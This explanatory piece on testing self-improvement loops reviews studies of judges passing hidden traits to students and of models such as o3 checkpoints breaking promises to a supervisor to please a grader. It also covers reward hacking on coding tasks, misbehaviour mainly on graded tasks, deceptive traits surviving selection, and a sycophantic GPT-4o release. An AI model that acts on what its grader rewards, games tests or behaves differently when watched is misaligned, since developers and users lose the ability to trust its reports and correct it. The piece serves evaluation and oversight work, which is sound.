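A judge can pass some of its traits to the model it scores, even if the scored outputs have no visible connection to those traits. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested whether a judge's preference for an animal could reach another model through scores alone. The student was a small Llama or Qwen model that wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The judge was a copy of the same model, given instructions or extra training that made it prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by how likely it would have been to write that list itself. The student never saw anything the judge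 wrote, and the rules for the lists excluded the animals' names.

After 80 training steps, Kim and Choi measured how likely the student was to name its judge's favourite animal as its own. Training changes a model in many ways unrelated to the judge's favourite animal, so they compared each student with a twin whose judge liked a different animal. They planned 48 settings and excluded two in which too few of the starting model's lists followed the format. In 17 of the other 46, the student's preference moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically significant amount. Six of those 17 settings used only numbers.

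The judge's taste affected its scores in ways that a reader would be unlikely to notice. With invented words, it slightly favoured lists that used the letters of its animal's name. With numbers, each animal made the judge lean towards larger or smaller ones. For the first training step, the effect on the student is approximately

change in preference ≈ η × N × corr(d, k) × σ_d × σ_k

where η is the learning rate and N the number of lists. For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' standardized scores, and k is how far training on the list would move the student towards the first animal. The other two terms are the standard deviations of d and k. As in hitchhiking, the change depends on a covariance. A judge with a strong taste has no effect at this step if the lists it favours are not the ones that move the student.

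Kim and Choi confirmed the cause in two settings by giving both twins the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared. In another test, they replaced the scores with ranks, and the transfer did not detectably change. This is a concern for the self-play procedure because it often uses only a judge's ranking of the outputs.

The effects were small. The ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names was typically about 7% higher in one twin than in the other. When the researchers sampled answers in 12 settings, the choice of animal shifted in only two, and neither shift was significant after correcting for the number of tests. The student models were also small, the training was short and the lists were artificial. A loop with 50 rounds might build up a larger effect, but nobody appears to have measured this.

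No transfer was detectable in any of the 46 settings when the judge came from the other model family, or in 16 combinations with larger judges, including some from the student's own family. These judges' tastes also affected their scores, but they favoured different lists, which tended not to move the student much. A weaker effect is still possible, though the average across all settings was clearly smaller than with a copy of the student as judge. The risk is therefore greatest in loops where a model judges its own variants.

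Kim and Choi then repeated the experiment in 12 settings, with judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, six settings showed significant transfer, but in two of these the student moved away from the judge's disposition. A judge that favored harshness made a Qwen student more likely to describe itself as harsh, even though the judge had scored only meaningless strings. The effect on the student's implied choices never exceeded one percentage point.

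Developers can look for this problem before training. They take a sample of the starting model's outputs and have the judge score them twice, once with instructions to value a disposition and once with instructions to value its opposite. If the scores differ more than they do between rewordings of the same instruction, the disposition affects the judge's scores. Developers then measure whether the outputs the judge favours would push the student towards the disposition. Of the 12 settings, the three with the weakest push showed no transfer at any point, and in the other nine the student began to move in the predicted direction. Two of those nine later reversed, so the test is better at identifying judges to avoid than at predicting where a long run will end. It also covers only dispositions that developers have thought to test for.

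### Good conduct that depends on being tested

A model may give honest answers because it has learned to be honest or because it has learned that its grader rewards honesty. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model give the same answers, so we can't tell them apart by comparing their answers. The difference matters when there is no grader or the grader makes mistakes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

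They measured this by changing those beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented articles, memos and similar documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other, these preferences were reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A model that cares about its developers' wishes should keep the promise more often when the leadership prefers honesty, and a reward-seeking model should keep it more often when the grader does.

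The researchers tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and had no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users or developers on neutral matters, such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents instead put users and leadership in conflict, the results changed comparatively little during the run, so the later versions are unlikely to have simply become more responsive to documents of any kind.

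Other evidence is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3, before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The difference could come from the model, its training or the replication itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two large open models that learned to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating carried over only partly to other tasks, and the models sometimes did not take obvious shortcuts. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that selection could favour and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

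Researchers have also begun to work out which kinds of training favour reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, reward-seeking can start as a very rare kind of reasoning and still dominate by the end of training if the training is varied enough.

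If real training works the same way, varying the self-play tasks may help a model learn to work out what the raters want, even though developers vary them so that candour doesn't stay limited to one kind of program. Either strategy would win comparisons, so good results on varied tasks are only weak evidence about why a model behaves well. Varied tasks are still worth using, because developers would know even less from a narrow set.

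A model can behave either better or worse when it seems to be tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a deliberately mistrained model misbehaved mainly on tasks that appeared to be graded. Developers can compare a model's behavior on obvious tests with its behavior on ordinary work, and continue to review samples of that work after release. A clear difference is a reason to reject the model, but finding no difference doesn't prove that none exists.

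### Why a fixed test gets worse

A test can also become less useful because selection favours whatever passes it. Eicher (2026) explored this in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, using simulated models that were each a collection of "beliefs". Every belief had a score on an alignment test and a true value, which the test didn't measure directly. A belief counted as deceptive if its test score was positive and its true value was negative. Models with higher average test scores left more copies in the next generation.

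If test scores and true values follow bell curves centred on zero, with a correlation of ρ, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The share of beliefs that are deceptive is 25% if the test is uncorrelated with true value, 17% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if it is 0.8. So even quite a good test leaves some deceptive beliefs for selection to act on.

In a second version, beliefs came from three clusters: benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, an average of 31.8% of the final models' beliefs were deceptive under a fixed test. Beliefs in the deceptive cluster scored as well on the test as benign ones, so selection did not favor either, but it did remove neutral beliefs with lower scores. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the 31.8% includes any deceptive beliefs that came from the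 other clusters. Some of the deceptive beliefs behind the apparent rise may therefore have been there from the start.

Eicher next compared several remedies with a fixed test. Replacing questions to target common deceptive beliefs did not help by itself and slightly lowered the average true value. Making the evaluator steadily better at recognizing true value cut the share of deceptive beliefs by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores also fell. Doing both and letting new beliefs enter by mutation worked best. It lowered the deceptive share by 8.7 percentage points and raised true value, with no significant loss in test scores.

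The numbers are weak evidence about real models, whose dispositions don't come as separate beliefs with fixed values. Eicher also didn't test the remedies in pairs, so it isn't clear that all three are necessary. But the simulation suggests that if the evaluator still can't tell a deceptive answer from a good one, adding new test questions alone may only change which deceptive answers win. For the coding model, developers would need both new programs and better ways to find out which notes were true.

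### Deciding whether to accept the final model

Developers should set the conditions for accepting a model before they see its results, and then stop changing the model. They need tasks that were not used in selection, judge training or earlier checks. The raters should also be new, because someone who has read notes from 50 rounds may be used to how the model glosses over problems. Most tasks should come from real use, with extra ones from areas where failure would do the most harm.

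The raters then compare the final model with the starting model, without knowing which is which. Comparing it only with the previous round's model could hide a slow decline. If candour falls by one percentage point per round, a check with 100 tasks is very unlikely to detect the loss in any single round, but after 20 rounds the loss totals 20 points. Since both models may share a fault, raters should also judge each output on its own and decide whether it is acceptable.

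Developers should next check traits that nobody selected for. For the coding model, these could include its refusal rate, its tendency to accept a user's wrong diagnosis, the correctness of its code and how often it reports flaws that don't exist. Programs can measure most of these on large samples. Detecting a rise in refusals from 5% to 8%, at the usual 5% significance level and with 80% power, takes about 1,060 prompts for each model. Testing 20 unrelated traits gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if none has changed, so developers should use new prompts to retest any trait that seems to have changed.

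A list of traits can't include a problem that nobody has imagined. Some people should therefore use the model freely and report anything odd, even if they can't say exactly what is wrong. OpenAI had such reports before it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025, but gave more weight to the favourable ratings from users.

A judge from another model family should then repeat a sample of the loop's comparisons. People can settle the cases where the two judges disagree and some where they agree, because judges from different companies can make the same mistake. A more expensive check would copy Kim and Choi's paired design. Developers would run a shorter version of the loop twice from the same starting model, with a judge from a different family each time, and compare the results. A difference that appears consistently across several pairs probably comes from the judges. No one has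 tried this as an acceptance check.

Outside auditors should choose their own tasks and have access to the starting model, the saved variants and the record of choices. To repeat the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, they would also need permission to train copies of the model, which ordinary users of a commercial system don't have. Developers should agree in advance that the auditors can report a failure to someone with the power to stop the release, because an inconvenient result may otherwise have no effect.

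The last part of the procedure is rollback, which means returning to an earlier version. Developers need to keep the last accepted model together with its instructions, tools and judge, and to practise restoring it. They can release the new model to a small share of users first, after writing down which findings would end the trial. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o. That is quick for a change in tone, but a model that was deleting people's files would need to be replaced sooner.

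If the model fails, the developers should find the cause before running the loop again, because the same judge and tasks may well produce the same fault. They also need fresh tasks for the next attempt. Even with new tasks each time, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable model will pass by chance. If each unacceptable model has a 5% chance of passing, at least one of ten will pass about 40% of the time. Developers should record every attempt and require stronger evidence after each failure.

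### How much a pass proves

Suppose the final model produces 3,000 notes on separate, randomly chosen programs, and checkers find no serious failure. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. Developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. As a quick rule, the upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials:

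| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model that writes a million notes a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them if its failure rate is just under 0.1%. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

The limit also depends on the checkers noticing every failure. If they notice 70% of them, a clean result only shows that the true rate is below about 0.14%. Similar trials also give less information than independent ones. If the 3,000 notes came from 100 programs, with 30 notes on each and a correlation of 0.1 between notes on the same program, they would count as about 770 independent trials, and the limit would be roughly 0.4%.

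These figures apply only to the kinds of work that the tests represented. A model that passed on short scripts might still hide flaws during a week-long task, or when a user gives it a reason to. Passing also doesn't show that the model would behave the same way without a grader, or that its training taught it to pursue honesty rather than approval. The result applies only to the version tested, so even one more round of selection or a new set of instructions means repeating at least part of the procedure.
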